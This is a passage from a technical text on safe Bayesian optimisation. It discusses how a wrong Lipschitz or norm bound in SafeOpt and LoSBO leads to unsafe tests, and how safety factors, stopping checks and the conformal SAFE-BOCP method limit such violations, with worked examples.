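A wrong B is sometimes easier to notice than a wrong L, because the GP predicts an interval for every input, including those the algorithm can test safely. If a new reading lies outside the predicted interval by more than measurement error can explain, the interval was wrong. If intervals from different rounds don't overlap at some input, at least one of them is wrong. The pseudocode from Sui and colleagues doesn't check for either problem, but a user could add a check. A wrong L produces no such sign on a plateau, where the scores are consistent with any slope limit, however small.

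Neither kind of check can confirm that a bound is right. A value of B that is too small can go unnoticed if the function varies little near the seed but strongly elsewhere.

A violation is easier to diagnose with LoSBO than with SafeOpt. LoSBO's guarantee is deterministic, so a single truly unsafe test proves that L or E was too small or that a seed was unsafe. SafeOpt's theorem allows a violation with probability δ even if all its premises hold, so a violation does not prove that one of them was false. With either algorithm, only a reading below h − E proves that the input was unsafe.

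### How often a wrong L leads to a violation

The derivations bound the worst-case damage, but they do not show how often a search with a given L runs an unsafe test. The main experiments on SafeOpt and LoSBO do not measure this either, because Fiedler and colleagues never made L too small.

Sui and colleagues may have unintentionally used an L that was too small in some runs, because some of their test functions may have been steeper than those they used to estimate L. Unsafe tests were still very rare, which suggests that a slightly low L is often harmless. But they do not report how many test functions exceeded the estimated L, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from this result.

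A direct test would keep the functions, kernel and noise fixed and lower L in stages from L\* to a small fraction of it. It would need to report how deep the violations are as well as how often they occur, because the two need not change together. In the example, lowering L from 3 to 2 adds an unsafe input to the certified set but does not increase the largest actual shortfall.

### Safety factors and other margins

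The simplest remedy is to multiply the best guess for L by a safety factor. If the factor is at least L\*/L, the bound is valid. A smaller factor above 1 still reduces the possible shortfall. If L\* is three times the guess, the shortfall can be twice the margin without a factor and half the margin with a factor of 2. As with any large L, the steps are shorter and the search may be unable to leave the seed.

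How much to inflate a guessed Lipschitz constant depends on where the guess came from. Fiedler and colleagues add 10 per cent to the slope of a known function, but that margin is no guide to how wrong an expert or a simulation might be. The user cannot determine from safe data, however plentiful, whether a factor of 1.5 or 10 is appropriate.

A user could instead raise the threshold inside the algorithm, so that it aims for h + b while the true limit stays at h. If the largest possible margin above h is m, a similar derivation shows that the buffer must be at least

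b = (1 − L/L\*) · m.

If L is half of L\*, the buffer b is half of the largest margin. The algorithm can step exactly as far from an input with that margin as it could with the correct L. It can step less far than the correct L would allow from inputs with smaller margins, and it can certify nothing from inputs with scores below h + b. Multiplying L by a factor therefore gives the same protection against a wrong slope while restricting the algorithm's steps less.

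The doubled noise bound in LoSBO's experiments acts as a small buffer of this kind. With noise of at most 0.01 and a margin of 1, it makes up for an L that is about 1 per cent too small, but it would not have hidden a serious error.

Sui and colleagues note that SafeOpt becomes less sensitive to the choice of L if it also certifies every input whose own lower bound is above h. This helps directly only if L is too large, because the extra test can add inputs to the safe set but cannot remove any. An input that a small L has wrongly certified stays certified. The test still helps indirectly, because it lets the search advance without the Lipschitz cone, so a cautious user can choose a very large L without slowing the search as much.

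For more protection, an algorithm could certify an input only if LoSBO's rule and the GP's current lower bound both allow it. The input would then be safe if L and E are both valid or if the GP's confidence bounds hold, even if the other assumptions are wrong. The safe set would be smaller than under either rule alone, so this makes sense mainly where testing an unsafe input would do serious harm.

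### Stopping when measurements contradict L

If no measurement error exceeds E, a noise-corrected slope above L between any two tested inputs proves that L is too small. A search could run this check after every test and stop at the first contradiction. SafeOpt could run a similar check with its confidence bounds, looking for two inputs with l_t(x) − u_t(x′) > L · d(x, x′). This version benefits from repeated measurements and also covers untested inputs.

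Whether the warning comes in time depends on the order of the tests. Suppose LoSBO runs on the example function with L = 2 and exact measurements (E = 0). The seed at 0 certifies inputs up to 0.50. If the algorithm tests 0.50 next, it finds a score of 0. The slope from the seed is then exactly 2, which does not contradict L. If it then tests 0.25 and finds a score of 1, the slope between 0.25 and 0.50 is 4, which exceeds L, so the check stops the search before any unsafe test.

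If the algorithm tests 0.25 first, it finds no slope and certifies every input up to 0.75 as safe. The next test may be at 0.60, where the score is −0.5. The slope between the two inputs is then about 4.3, and the check stops the search, but only after the unsafe test has been run.

With exact measurements, every unsafe test triggers the check. The supporting input could certify x′ only if a score falling from it at slope L would still be at or above h at x′, so a score below h means that the slope was steeper than L. With noise, a violation deeper than 2E always triggers the check, but a shallower one may look like measurement error.

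In SafeOpt, the contradiction appears by the time the upper bound at the unsafe input falls below h. The original algorithm then stops testing this input but keeps using the same L for its neighbours. It is better to end the run, or at least to rebuild the safe set from the seeds with a larger L. The old measurements remain usable, because SafeOpt computes its confidence bounds without L. But the observed slope is only a lower limit on L\*, so the user again needs outside knowledge to choose the new value.

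### Limiting the share of violations

Conformal methods start from the opposite end. They do not try to rule out violations with an assumption about the function, but count them and become more cautious when there are too many. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, propose an algorithm of this kind, called SAFE-BOCP. Conformal prediction is a family of techniques for calibrating the uncertainty of a model, and the online version does so with feedback on the model's past decisions. The user chooses a tolerated violation rate α above 0, and the algorithm ensures that

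(number of unsafe tests in T rounds) / T ≤ α.

When the algorithm can observe without noise whether a test was safe, this holds with certainty for any unknown function. It doesn't require L, B or the right kernel.

Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, set out the update rule in full. Let e_t be 1 if test t was unsafe and 0 otherwise. The algorithm keeps a running score a_t of how far the violations exceed the allowance, and uses it to set the scaling factor of the confidence bounds:

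a_{t+1} = a_t + η · (e_t − α′),

β_{t+1} = Φ⁻¹( (1 + clip(a_{t+1})) / 2 ).

The update rate η sets how strongly the algorithm reacts. The function clip restricts the score to the range from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a score of 0.95 gives β = 1.96. The allowance per test, α′, is slightly different from α:

α′ = ( Tα − 1 − (1 − a_1)/η ) / (T − 1).

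When the score reaches 1, the scaling factor becomes infinite, so no lower confidence bound is above the threshold and only the seeds remain in the safe set. While the algorithm tests seeds, it makes no errors and the score falls. The score can therefore never rise much above 1, which limits the total number of errors. The formula for α′ makes this limit equal to Tα, which gives the guarantee.

With 100 tests, α = 0.1, η = 0.5 and a starting score of 0.95, the allowance α′ is about 0.09. If the first test is unsafe, the score rises to 1.41, and the algorithm can test only seeds for the next ten rounds. If the first ten tests are all safe, the score falls to 0.50 and β falls from 1.96 to about 0.68. The method thus takes more risk as long as the tests are safe, possibly until it causes a violation. This is reasonable if some violations are acceptable, because a search that never used its allowance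 would be needlessly cautious.

The method also cannot replace a valid L where no violation is acceptable. The counting argument requires α′ to be at least 0. If the starting score is at most 1, this requires Tα to be at least 1, so the budget must allow at least one unsafe test. In a search with 20 tests, one unsafe test is a rate of 5 per cent. A higher starting score avoids this condition, but if the budget is less than one violation, the algorithm never tests any point beyond the seeds.

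The rule counts violations but ignores how far each one falls below the threshold. A test that misses the threshold by 0.01 and one that wrecks the machine both set e_t to 1. When L is too small, the Lipschitz approach instead limits the size of each violation, through the ratio L\*/L, but not the number of violations.

SAFE-BOCP adjusts β_t and does not use a Lipschitz bound. A similar rule could in principle raise L after each violation, because the counting argument only needs a setting at which the algorithm returns to inputs known to be safe. However, the rule would still detect that L was too small only through unsafe tests.

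If the safety readings are noisy, the algorithm may count an unsafe test as safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a second, more cautious version that compensates for such mistakes and keeps the violation rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. This version requires a known limit on the probability of large upward errors, but still no knowledge of the function.

King's College London, where SAFE-BOCP originated, published a short account of two comparisons with SafeOpt. When the algorithms recommended films, SafeOpt failed to meet the safety requirement, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of poorly rated films within each chosen limit. When they optimised a chemical reactor, the version of SAFE-BOCP for noisy readings met its target at every noise level, but SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large enough. This is probably because a higher noise level widens SafeOpt's confidence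 bounds and makes it more cautious. A guarantee that limits the share of bad choices best suits problems like film recommendation, where a bad choice annoys a user but does not end the search.

Avery and colleagues extend the method to cases where safety depends on an unobservable comparison. In their example, a blood-pressure drug trial, each patient should do about as well as under standard care. A patient who receives the new drug has no outcome under standard care, so the algorithm cannot directly determine whether e_t should be 0 or 1. Avery and colleagues therefore use earlier data from standard care to compute an upper limit on the missing outcome. For each patient, the probability that this limit is too low is at most ε. They count a violation if the new drug does worse than the limit by more than a tolerated amount. Because a real violation can go uncounted when the limit is too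 low, they lower the target rate. The guarantee now also requires that the earlier patients be comparable to the new ones, or that the user know how to reweight the data.
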